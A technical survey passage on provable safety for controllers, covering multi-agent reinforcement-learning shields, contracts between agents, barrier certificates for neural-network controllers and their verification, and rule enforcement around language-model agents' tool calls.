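| Filter | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Safe joint actions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent filters | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
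| Agent 2 promises to choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Agent 1 promises to choose 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |
| One filter for both agents | depends on agent 2 | depends on agent 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |

Separate filters cannot keep all three safe joint actions, because they would have to allow each agent both choices, which would also allow the unsafe joint action $(1,1)$.

Deriving each agent's filter from a model of the whole system is easy to get wrong. Suppose each agent sees only its own choice and permits 1 because 1 occurs in the safe pair $(1,0)$. Both agents can then choose 1, which produces the unsafe pair $(1,1)$. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) therefore uses the same rule that stopped the car from coasting, which counts an observation as safe only if every full state consistent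 with it is safe.

### Shields that see every agent's choice

A *central shield* receives the proposed actions of all agents at every step and corrects them together. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) computes one by solving the safety game for the joint system. If the agents propose an unsafe combination, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalizes the agents whose actions it changed. For example, if one robot in a corridor proposes to stay in its cell and a second robot proposes to move into that cell from the neighbouring one, the shield makes both stay and penalizes only the second.

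As with a single agent, the model used for the shield can be coarse. For the corridor it contains only the distance between the robots, and for a search-and-rescue team ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest a rough map made from satellite pictures. The single-agent proof also holds when the joint action replaces the single action, so a central shield allows every safe combination of actions. However, every agent must send its proposed action and wait for an answer at every step, and any network delay shrinks the safe region. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

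ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' *factored shields* reduce the computation by dividing the joint state space, for example into areas of a map. Each shield covers the agents currently in its area, and agents join or leave it at the border. Inside its area, a factored shield works like a central one and needs the same messages. Brorholt and colleagues object that this saves little unless very few agents ever interact. If ten robots can be in one area at once, its shield has to cover all ten.

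Another approach assigns shields to groups of agents instead of regions of the map. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* proposes shields that merge and split as the state of the environment changes, and it claims formal safety guarantees. Brorholt and colleagues point out that dynamic shields don't guarantee lasting safety because they look only a fixed number of steps ahead. The car coasted into a losing state for the same reason, under a shield that looked two moves ahead.

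### Splitting a central shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the messages. They start from a finished central shield and divide it into one filter per agent:

1. For each state of the central shield, pick one safe joint action and permit each agent its part of it.
2. Try to add another action to one agent's permissions.
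3. Keep the addition if every combination of permitted actions is still safe and every agent can still tell which state the shield will be in next.
4. Repeat until nothing more can be added.

In the doorway example, the procedure can start from $(0,0)$ and add 1 for agent 1. It then cannot add 1 for agent 2, because that would permit $(1,1)$. The result is the same as if agent 2 had promised to wait. If the procedure tried agent 2 first, agent 1 would have to wait, and the team would lose its best joint action. The method is sound because it checks every combination in advance, but it has no information about which combinations the agents will need.

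Agents with these separate filters performed about as well as agents with a central shield on several tasks. Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in grid worlds, including one in which the agents have momentum, compared with thousands during training without a shield. Splitting the shield does not reduce the size of the problem, because the central shield must be computed first. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid this by learning the shield without a given model or safety specification. With neither a model nor a specification, nobody can prove a guarantee of the kind defined at the start.

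### Promises in a fixed order

A *contract* states what an agent assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Contracts let us compute each agent's filter separately instead of solving the joint game. Brorholt and colleagues demonstrate this with a line of cars. Learned agents control every car except the front one, which may do anything its model allows. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second, it chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

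Only the last car can guarantee the obvious requirement for each car, which is to keep a safe gap to the car ahead. Any other car might be hit from behind, and in this model a collision damages and stops both cars, so the car that was hit can no longer control the gap in front of it. Observing the gap behind it would not help, because it still could not control the driver there.

The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. The last car needs no such assumption, so its filter works whatever the others do. The next car assumes only that the last car will not hit it, which the last car's filter ensures, so the next car's filter works too. The same argument applies to each car up to the front. An agent may rely only on guarantees established earlier in this order, so no guarantee depends on itself.

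The agents exchange no messages while driving, so they cannot agree at each moment on who will give way, and they lose some freedom compared with a central shield. But their separate filters take far less computation. For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, the computation of a central shield was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate filters took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, they computed a filter for one car in 6.5 seconds and could reuse it for all nine agents in a line of ten cars.

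The promises also simplified the training. Because the filters rule out collisions from behind, nothing that happens to a car depends on the cars behind it. So Brorholt and colleagues could train the agents one at a time, starting just behind the front car, and each agent learned behind the same drivers it would later follow. They scored the results by the gaps between the cars, so a lower score means a tighter line. Agents trained this way scored 26,435, while cars that chose at random among the permitted actions scored 71,871. A single policy that controlled all nine cars did only slightly better than random choice.

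The designer has to supply the promises and their order. Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art" and leave automating it to future work. Some systems have no suitable order. If the cars drive around a ring road, for example, every car depends on the one behind it, and there is no last car.

### Promises that depend on each other

Showing that each car on the ring road keeps its promise if the others keep theirs does not prove that all the promises hold. In the doorway example, suppose both agents promise that they will never both choose 1. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 keeps this promise, which rules out $(1,1)$, so agent 1 forbids neither choice. Agent 2 reasons the same way, and both robots drive into the doorway. Each agent correctly showed that its promise holds if the other's does, but these two conditional statements are also true when both promises are broken.

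Adalat and colleagues repair the argument by checking all the promises and all the filters together. Their method adds an automaton for each promise to the model, as for the booking rule, and starts with the set $W_0$ of combined states in which nobody has broken a promise. It then deletes states in rounds:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, x \in W_k : \text{some } R = R^1 \times \dots \times R^n \text{ has } T(x,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for every } a \in R \,\}$$

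Here $R^i$ is the non-empty set of actions that the filter allows agent $i$ to take, and $R$ contains every combination of allowed actions. The method certifies a contract if the promises together imply the safety rule and the starting state remains after all the rounds.

This avoids the circularity because the proof is by induction over time steps. At the start, no agent has broken a promise. If none has broken one by step $t$, the system is in a surviving state, and every combination of permitted actions leads to another surviving state, so none breaks one at step $t+1$ either. On the ring road, a car is undamaged because no collision has happened yet, and an undamaged car can keep its distance for one more step. In the doorway example, the method rejects the filters that permit both choices to both agents, because $(1,1)$ would break the promises immediately.

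A permitted set may contain a single action, so certifying the promises is no harder than finding a safe strategy for a central controller of the same combined model. Partial views cause difficulty later, when each agent has to work out its permitted set from the contract and its own observations. Agents that all see the full state can look up their sets in the same table. The safety theorem assumes that other agents can also work out theirs, and the designer has to establish this separately.

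The agents exchange no information while they act, but they must agree in advance on which contract is in force. During training, the system tries out certified contracts and favours those that have recently yielded the most reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, because the proof for a contract covers only runs that begin in one of its certified starting states.

#### The experiments

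Adalat and colleagues tested circular contracts on six tasks, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting. The standard versions of the tasks have two or three learning agents. The search for contracts went as follows:

| Task | Contracts considered | Certified | Certified and stricter than the safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Routing connections on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
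| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Foraging in pairs | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |
| Pressure plates | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Independent filters cannot enforce the safety rule on three of the tasks (the warehouse, the connections and the pressure plates), because an agent can break the rule without being at fault. On the other tasks, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with independent filters and almost as much as agents with a central shield.

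In the pressure-plate example, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, heads for the goal. The runner must always have a way back until it gets there. An independent filter has to account for the possibility that a holder steps off its plate and lets a door close, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If both holders promise to stay until the runner has reached the goal, the runner's filter can let the runner through.

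This is good evidence that promises are useful, but weaker evidence for the new method. The holders' promises don't depend on anyone else, so contracts in a fixed order would also have worked. The filter used for comparison never lets the runner through a door, so it was easy to beat. The search considered only two contracts for this task, so we also learn little about whether a program could find useful promises without help.

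### Agents that see different things

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) combines separate filters with sets of possible states. The agents move around a grid and must never share a cell. Each agent sees only the cells within a certain radius and the rough direction of its target, and the agents cannot communicate.

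The designer describes which states the team may enter next, possibly depending on the current state. A program turns this description into a rule for the team and, for each situation, picks the largest set of permissions in which every combination of permitted actions is safe. Each agent tracks all the situations that fit its own observations and may take only the actions that the rule permits it in every one of them.

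Because the rule can also depend on how many steps have passed, even agents that see nothing can avoid each other. In one example, two blind agents need to cross each other's paths. The description lists three successive positions for the team, and each agent only has to count the steps. A model checker confirmed that the probability of a collision is zero.

Yang and Yoshida tested two descriptions on random grids. The cautious one applies a single rule to all situations, and the permissive one has a separate rule for each combination of observations. In these tests, the agents picked at random among the permitted actions. The results for a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles were:

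| Agents | View radius | Shield | Collision | No permitted action | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 0.727 | 0 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 2 | cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 3 | – | none | 0.969 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1 | cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0 | 0.414 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 0.022 | 0.533 |

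With two agents and a radius of 2, the permissive shield eliminated collisions and more than tripled the share of runs in which both agents arrived. Part of this gain arises because the agents moved at random, and random agents without a shield usually collide before they arrive. The shield also helped agents that had learned to reach their targets. In a separate test on a 3-by-3 grid, trained agents with the permissive shield performed best.

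With three agents and a radius of 1, the permissive shield ran out of actions in 41.4 per cent of runs. The absence of collisions in those runs is weaker evidence for the shield, because it had stopped giving the agents any instructions. A safe option still existed, since three agents that all stand still never collide, and the cautious shield never ran out of actions on the same task. The permissive shield failed because no action was permitted in every situation that an agent considered possible, as with the two swerves in opposite directions. Increasing the radius to 2 cut these failures to 2.2 per cent of runs.

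### Why no algorithm always succeeds

A better method could reduce such failures, but no method can succeed in every case, because synthesis is undecidable even for two processes that receive different inputs. *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) proves this.

Their proof uses two processes that receive separate signals from the environment. On each signal, a process must print the next configuration of a Turing machine, a complete record of the machine's memory at one step of a computation. Neither process can observe how many signals the other has received. The specification requires the printouts to match when both processes are printing the configuration for the same step. When one process is exactly one step ahead, its printout must follow from the other's by the machine's rules. A wrong configuration would violate the specification for some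 timing of the signals, so both processes must print the true computation.

To obtain a safety property, one can add the rule that neither process ever prints a halted configuration. Correct processes then exist if and only if the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for all machines. The limit on finding cutoffs also comes from this undecidability. Stavros Tripakis proved similar results for supervisory control in *Undecidable Problems of Decentralized Observation and Control on Regular Languages* (2004).

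In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (2005), Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe showed that distributed synthesis is undecidable exactly when the arrangement of processes contains an *information fork*, a pair of processes that each receive information from the environment that the other cannot obtain. Without a fork, the processes can be ranked so that each has at least as much information as the next. An algorithm can then solve the problem, although its running time can grow by a further exponential with each additional process.

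The two agents at the doorway see the same things, so they have no fork. The cars in the platoon do, since each measures a gap that the others cannot see. Brorholt and colleagues still found their filters in seconds, so a fork doesn't make every platoon hard to control. Their algorithm always finishes because it considers only memoryless filters that fit the promises it was given. If it finds none, other promises or filters with memory might still work.

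A designer can also remove the fork by adding communication. If each car passed all its readings to the car behind, every car would have at least as much information as those ahead of it. The guarantee would then depend on the network delivering these messages in time.

If the fork has to stay, a designer can limit how much memory each agent may use. Schewe and Finkbeiner introduced this approach in *Bounded Synthesis* (2007). Suppose each of two agents has two memory states, four possible observations and three actions. An agent's program specifies an action and the next memory state for every combination of memory state and observation. This gives 6^8, or about 1.7 million, possible programs for each agent and about 2.8 × 10^12 pairs. A solver can search the pairs without listing them, and any solution it finds comes with a full guarantee. If it proves that no pair works, the designer can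 allow a third memory state and try again. If no solution of any size exists, the search may never end.

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) also restricts the search in order to handle agents that observe different things. As Yang and Yoshida describe the method, a satisfiability solver decides whether each agent can be given a set of permitted actions such that the central shield would allow every combination. There are finitely many possibilities, so the solver always reaches an answer. A negative answer means that this central shield cannot be divided, but the agents may still have a safe way to act that the shield's list of states cannot express.

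## Proving safety for neural-network controllers

Apart from the clocks in CIRCA's models, the systems described so far have finitely many states. A real car's distance and speed can take any value in a range, and a neural network that drives the car receives those values directly. An engineer could divide each range into cells and solve the safety game on the cells, but a system with 12 variables and ten cells per variable has 10^12 cells.

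A *barrier certificate* makes such a list unnecessary. It is a function on states whose value proves that the system cannot cross from a safe set into failure. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced the idea in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004).

### A function that cannot fall below zero

Suppose the state $x$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

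where $u$ is the action, $f$ describes how the system moves by itself, and $g$ describes how the action changes that motion. A *control barrier function* is a smooth function $h$ that is negative in every failure state. In addition, wherever $h(x) \ge 0$, at least one available action must satisfy

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

for a fixed positive number $\alpha$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is close to zero.

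To see why this keeps the system safe, suppose that $h$ is positive at the start and the controller always takes an action that satisfies the condition. Then

$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; h(x(0))\, e^{-\alpha t}$$

The right side shrinks but never reaches zero, so $h$ stays positive and the system never enters a failure state. A start at exactly $h = 0$ needs an additional technical argument. The proof does not require listing states or computing trajectories.

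For a one-dimensional example, let $x$ be the car's distance from the wall, and suppose the controller sets the speed $u$ directly, from 0 to 3 metres per second. Then $\dot{x} = -u$. With $h(x) = x$, the condition becomes $u \le \alpha x$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the car may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, and 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. It keeps slowing down and never touches the wall.

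Real cars cannot change speed instantly. If the controller sets an acceleration $u$ between −1 and 1, the state consists of the distance $d$ and the speed $v$, and $h = d$ no longer works. Its rate of change is $-v$ whatever the controller does, so a fast car near the wall has no action that satisfies the condition. Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem:

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2}, \qquad \dot{h} = -v\,(1+u)$$

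Full braking ($u = -1$) makes the rate of change of $h$ zero, so the condition holds wherever $h \ge 0$. The function $h$ serves the same purpose as the formula $d \ge v(v-1)/2$ in the game version of the car.

### Replacing an action with the nearest safe one

A control barrier function can serve as a shield around any policy. If the policy proposes $\hat{u}$, the filter executes the admissible action closest to it:

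$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - \hat{u} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The condition is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve within each control step. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada applied the method to adaptive cruise control in 2014.

For the car with $\alpha = 1$, the condition is $u \le h/v - 1$. This is what happens if the policy always proposes full acceleration, $\hat{u} = 1$:

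| Distance | Speed | $h$ | Highest admissible acceleration | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | accelerates at 1, as proposed |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | accelerates at 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | brakes at half strength |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | brakes fully |

The filter adjusts the policy's actions by varying amounts, whereas the earlier shields either allowed or blocked each action. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene later and brake harder. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the car would already have to brake gently in the second row.

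As with any shield, retraining the policy does not affect the proof. But the proof assumes that the filter updates the action continuously, while a real filter does so at intervals. In the one-dimensional example, a car 4 metres from the wall will hit it if the car holds its permitted speed of 2 metres per second for three seconds between updates. An engineer therefore has to add a margin for the time between updates.

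### Learning a certificate

The hard part is finding $h$. For systems whose dynamics are polynomials, an optimizer can search for a polynomial $h$ together with a proof that it works. The proof writes each quantity that must not be negative as a sum of squares. This method quickly becomes too slow as the number of variables grows. For other systems, engineers increasingly train a neural network to serve as $h$, in a loop:

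1. Sample states and train the network on them, with a penalty wherever it violates one of the conditions.
2. Have a verifier search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state and others near it to the training data, and return to step 1.
4. If it proves that no such state exists, stop.

The loop can train a controller at the same time. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) start with 30,000 samples, add 20 slightly altered copies of every counterexample, and allow up to 100 rounds. Retraining such a controller later requires verifying it again.

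The loop may never succeed. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban et al., 2025) notes that no algorithm can decide safety for all systems with continuous states, even if their speeds are constant within each region of the state space. A failed search does not show that the system is unsafe, since a different network or more training might have worked.

Without step 2, a good fit doesn't prove safety. Suppose training produces $h = d - 0.49v^2$, which is almost right for the car. A car that starts 4.41 metres from the wall at speed 3 has $h = 0$, which counts as safe. But it needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.4. With $\alpha = 1$, the violations lie in a thin band just inside the boundary $h = 0$. The band covers 0.6 per cent of the states with distances up to 5 and speeds up to 3, so 100 random samples would miss it more than half the time.

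A fixed number of samples covers a space less densely as the number of variables grows. In eight dimensions, 2,000 points are about as dense as a grid with fewer than three points along each axis.

### How a verifier checks every state

Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 on/off combinations. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network can violate a given property is NP-complete, and all known exact algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. Their solver still handled networks of 300 units, which were used in place of collision-avoidance tables for aircraft.

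*Bound propagation* avoids the combinations by calculating, layer by layer, limits that the network's output cannot exceed. Consider a network with two units,

$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

and suppose we want to prove that it is never negative. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so simple subtraction gives only $N(x) \ge -1$. This estimate is loose because it combines the first unit's value at $x = -1$ with the second unit's value at $x = 1$.

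*Linear* bound propagation tracks how both units depend on $x$. In this range, the first unit equals $x+1$ and the second is at most $(x+1)/2$. The difference is therefore at least $(x+1)/2$, which is never negative.

*Branch and bound* splits the range wherever the bounds are too loose. If we split at $x = 0$, even the simple bounds are enough. On the left, the second unit is 0 and the first is at least 0. On the right, the first is at least 1 and the second is at most 1.

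A barrier condition is harder to check than a network's output, because it multiplies the network's gradient by the system's dynamics. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended the method to gradients. They divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex they do the following:

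1. Calculate linear bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics.
2. Combine them into linear bounds on the barrier condition.
3. Accept the simplex if the bounds prove that the condition holds throughout, or that $h$ is negative throughout.
4. Report a counterexample if the opposite bounds prove a violation.
5. Otherwise, split the simplex along its longest edge and check both halves.

They compared the method with dReal, the solver that HyCIRCA used, on six networks for systems with two to four state variables:

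| Units per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result |

The method proved the conditions everywhere in the chosen region for all six networks, on an ordinary PC with an old graphics card. It was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two networks that dReal finished. The longest check, which took three million regions, was for one of the smaller networks, so network size is not the only obstacle. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and four variables are very few for a robot.

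The proof also covers only the chosen region, so the designer has to show separately that the system cannot leave it through a side where $h$ is still positive.

### Asking a language model for the certificate

As with UCLearn's learned prophecies, the guarantee comes from the final check, so candidates for $h$ can come from any source. Taheri and colleagues used language models to propose formulas for 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the model also had to design the controller. Their software looks up certificates for similar systems, prompts the model for a candidate, tests it on 5,000 samples, and, if it passes, sends it to a solver to attempt a proof. If either check fails, the model gets feedback and tries again.

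| Model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 46 |

Newer models have since replaced both. Most of the gain seems to come from letting the full method try up to 25 candidates per system. Given similar examples, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 systems on its first attempt, only eight more than with the single prompt.

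The benchmark also includes some easy problems. One published example shrinks every state to a hundredth of its size in one step, so a circle around the origin is enough to prove safety. The ten systems that Claude Sonnet 4 could not solve combine trigonometric and exponential terms in complicated ways, and the solvers often timed out on such systems too.

The final check is less reliable for some of the nonlinear systems because the verifier may replace difficult terms with Taylor approximations, and the proof must then account for the approximation error.

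### Certificates for many agents

Ten cars with two variables each form a joint system of 20 variables, which is too many for any of these checks. The alternative is to give each agent its own certificate that depends only on what is nearby.

In *GCBF+* (2025), Songyuan Zhang and colleagues trained one barrier function for all agents. Its input is a graph of an agent's neighbours and nearby obstacles, so it works for teams of any size. They used a few agents in training and up to 1,024 in tests. They also proved that a function that satisfies their conditions everywhere keeps a team of any size safe. But training enforces the conditions only on samples, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, the method does not include formal verification, so the theorem does not guarantee safety in the tests with 1,024 agents.

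#### Vector certificates

Zhou and colleagues give each agent $i$ a barrier function $h_i$ that depends on its own state and its neighbours' states. An agent's neighbourhood $N_i$ consists of the agent itself and the nearest agents within its sensing radius, up to a fixed number. The certificate is valid if every agent's controller ensures that

$$\dot{h}_i \;\ge\; \sum_{j \in N_i} \mu_{ij}\, h_j \qquad \text{with } \mu_{ij} \ge 0 \text{ whenever } j \ne i$$

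The proof resembles the one for promises that depend on each other. Suppose all the functions start above zero and $h_i$ is the first to reach zero. Its own term in the sum is then zero, and its neighbours' terms are not negative. So $h_i$ cannot be decreasing at that moment, and no agent can be the first to fail. The weight $\mu_{ii}$ may be negative, which lets an agent's safety margin shrink while $h_i$ is still positive.

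This argument assumes that the neighbourhood stays the same. When another agent comes within range, $h_i$ gets a new input and could jump from positive to negative, so a complete proof has to exclude such jumps.

To prove that the agents also reach their goals, Zhou and colleagues use a second set of functions that measure how far each agent is from its goal. The coupling condition for these functions is stricter, because all eigenvalues of the whole weight matrix must have negative real parts. Otherwise, the agents could keep pushing one another away from their goals.

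The verifier works with a learned model of the dynamics that advances in steps of $T$ seconds. To carry the result over to the real system, the inequality for $h_i$ must hold with a margin of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\,\big(L_{h} L_{x} + L_{\dot{h}}\big)\,M_{x} + L_{h}\,\hat{\epsilon}$$

The first term covers what can happen between steps, and the second covers errors in the learned model. $M_x$ is the highest rate at which the state can change. $L_h$, $L_x$ and $L_{\dot{h}}$ bound how sharply $h_i$, the dynamics and the rate of change of $h_i$, respectively, vary with the state, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the largest model error on a grid of test points.

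The error could be larger between the grid points, and this margin does not allow for that. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use a more careful bound:

$$\epsilon = \hat{\epsilon} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(L_f + L_{\tilde{f}}\big)\,|\Delta|$$

Here $|\Delta|$ is the diagonal of a grid cell, and $L_f$ and $L_{\tilde{f}}$ limit how sharply the real and learned dynamics vary. If both limits are 2 and the diagonal is 0.1, the possible error rises by 0.2, which can be much more than the measured error. The designer has to know $L_f$ from physics because samples alone cannot establish it.

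The 2025 paper applies this bound to string stability, which means disturbances do not grow as they pass from agent to agent. Its coupling condition is that the weights an agent gives to itself and its neighbours sum to less than 1. String stability prevents stop-and-go waves in a platoon but does not by itself rule out collisions.

#### Reusing a certificate

In the 2026 paper, training and verifying certificates for three vehicles that follow a leader took 37 minutes. The same process took two hours for six vehicles and did not finish for 30. Zhou and colleagues therefore reused the three-vehicle controllers and certificates for platoons of 30 and 300, without further training or verification.

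Their theorem, as stated, does not cover this step. It requires each agent in the new system to correspond to a *different* agent in the verified system, with the same dynamics and a matching neighbourhood. A certificate can therefore carry over to a system of the same size or smaller, but not from three vehicles to 300.

A stronger theorem may be possible for safety, because each agent's inequality involves only its surroundings. But a platoon of three may be too short to contain every situation that occurs in the middle of a long one. Proving that the agents reach their goals would also require rechecking the eigenvalues for the larger matrix.

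#### Certificates without a model

Akbarzadeh, Samari and colleagues (2025), in *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks*, compute certificates for subsystems whose equations nobody knows. They record one short run of each subsystem and look for a controller and certificate that work for every set of equations consistent with the data. The guarantee is absolute, but it has several conditions:

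- The dynamics are polynomials with a known maximum degree.
- The designer knows how strongly the subsystems affect one another.
- The measurement noise stays within a known limit.
- The recorded run is varied enough, which a test on the data can confirm.

The subsystems must also be weakly coupled. In this method, low values of the certificate $B_i$ are safe, and $B_i$ must shrink at a rate $\varepsilon_i$ except for the influence of the neighbours. A *small-gain condition* then requires that each subsystem's own rate of shrinking exceed the total influence it has on the others:

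$$\varepsilon_j \;>\; \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\rho_i}{\phi_j}$$

where the sum runs over the subsystems that $j$ affects. The number $\rho_i$ measures how sensitive subsystem $i$ is to its neighbours, and $\phi_j$ relates the size of subsystem $j$'s state to its certificate value.

Akbarzadeh and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks of 1,000 to 2,000 subsystems with two or three variables each. Each subsystem needed 11 to 20 samples and about 4 to 10 seconds of computing. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of subsystems, which is why the method could handle by far the largest networks of any proof in this section. The coupling between subsystems was often very weak. In a fully connected network of 1,000 chaotic oscillators, the coupling coefficient was 0.00002.

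The theorem's guarantee is also limited, because its proof treats the network as unsafe only if *all* subsystems are in their unsafe sets at once. The certificate for the whole network is the sum of the subsystems' certificates. In the network of oscillators, this sum may start as high as about 479,000, while a single oscillator in its unsafe set may contribute as little as about 490. The sum therefore cannot rule out that one oscillator enters its unsafe set while the others stay safe.

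For identical subsystems, an argument like the one for vector certificates would close this gap. If every $B_i$ starts below the same limit, and the neighbours' combined influence on each $B_i$ is weaker than its own rate of shrinking, no $B_i$ can be the first to cross the limit, so each subsystem would be safe individually.

### Control envelopes

The proofs so far use fixed numbers for quantities such as braking strength. A *control envelope* is a set of conditions that determine which actions are safe in each state, usually with symbols instead of fixed numbers. The models are *hybrid systems*, like HyCIRCA's, with continuous motion between discrete decisions.

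Suppose the car's controller makes a decision at least every $T$ seconds and can either accelerate at $A$ or brake at $b$. Braking is always allowed. Accelerating is allowed only if the car could still stop in time after accelerating for a full $T$ seconds. In that time it covers $vT + AT^2/2$ metres and reaches a speed of $v + AT$, so the condition is

$$d \;\ge\; vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b}$$

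The proof shows that every decision preserves the property $d \ge v^2/(2b)$, so the car can always stop before the wall. It holds for all positive values of $A$, $b$ and $T$. With $A = b = 1$ and $T = 0.5$, a car at speed 2 may accelerate if it is at least 4.25 metres away. This condition accounts for the delay between decisions, which the barrier filter left out.

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from André Platzer's group, checks such proofs step by step. Platzer and Jan-David Quesel used its predecessor, KeYmaera, in *European Train Control System* (2009) to prove that trains following that system's rules stay within the track they have permission to use. Their proof gives an explicit relation that speed, braking power and remaining track must satisfy, which an operator can apply to another train by inserting that train's figures.

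Symbolic proofs need formulas that people can write down, and often a person to guide the prover. The final step is usually to decide whether an inequality holds for all real numbers, and the general algorithm for this takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Symbolic proofs therefore suit systems with a few well-understood variables better than a robot with dozens of joints. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) removes some of the manual work by automatically deriving the conditions of an envelope from a game between the controller and its environment.

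An envelope can also simplify the verification of a neural network. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer turn a proven envelope into a condition on the network's output for a single decision. A verifier then only has to check that the network never chooses an action outside the envelope, and the envelope's proof extends the result to unlimited time. For the car, the verifier checks that the network never accelerates when the inequality is false. Developers must repeat the check after retraining the network, but the proof about the car's motion stays valid as long as the brakes are at least as strong as $b$.

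## Enforcing rules on networks of language-model agents

No current verifier can prove how a language model will respond to every input, because the model has billions of parameters and takes whole conversations as input. The largest neural network that Vertovec and colleagues verified has 512 hidden units and takes only a few numbers. Researchers therefore leave the model's behaviour unspecified and prove guarantees about the software around it.

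### The model as a nondeterministic choice

A *language-model agent* combines a model with a set of tools and a program that connects the two. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe such a system as a repeating cycle:

1. The program sends the model the conversation so far.
2. The model returns text.
3. If the text contains a *tool call*, a structured request such as "cancel reservation RES123", the program extracts it and passes it to the tool.
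4. The program adds the tool's output to the conversation and starts again.

The language model can change a booking only through step 3, so a formal model of the system can replace the language model with a nondeterministic choice in which any tool call may come next. This over-approximates the language model's behavior, since it includes every call the language model could make and many that it never would. The rest of the system is ordinary software. If the verifier tracks only the facts that the rules mention, this software has finitely many states, and a model checker can search them all.

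Suppose the program around the booking agent records whether a report has arrived since the customer's last change, and blocks any cancellation until one has. The rule then holds whatever calls the model makes. As with a shield, the proof remains valid if the model is retrained, given a new prompt or replaced with another company's model.

The search can also find errors in the program. For example, the program might resend a cancel command after a network timeout without looking at its record. The model checker would return a run in which the customer changes the booking during the timeout and the second command cancels a version that nobody has checked.

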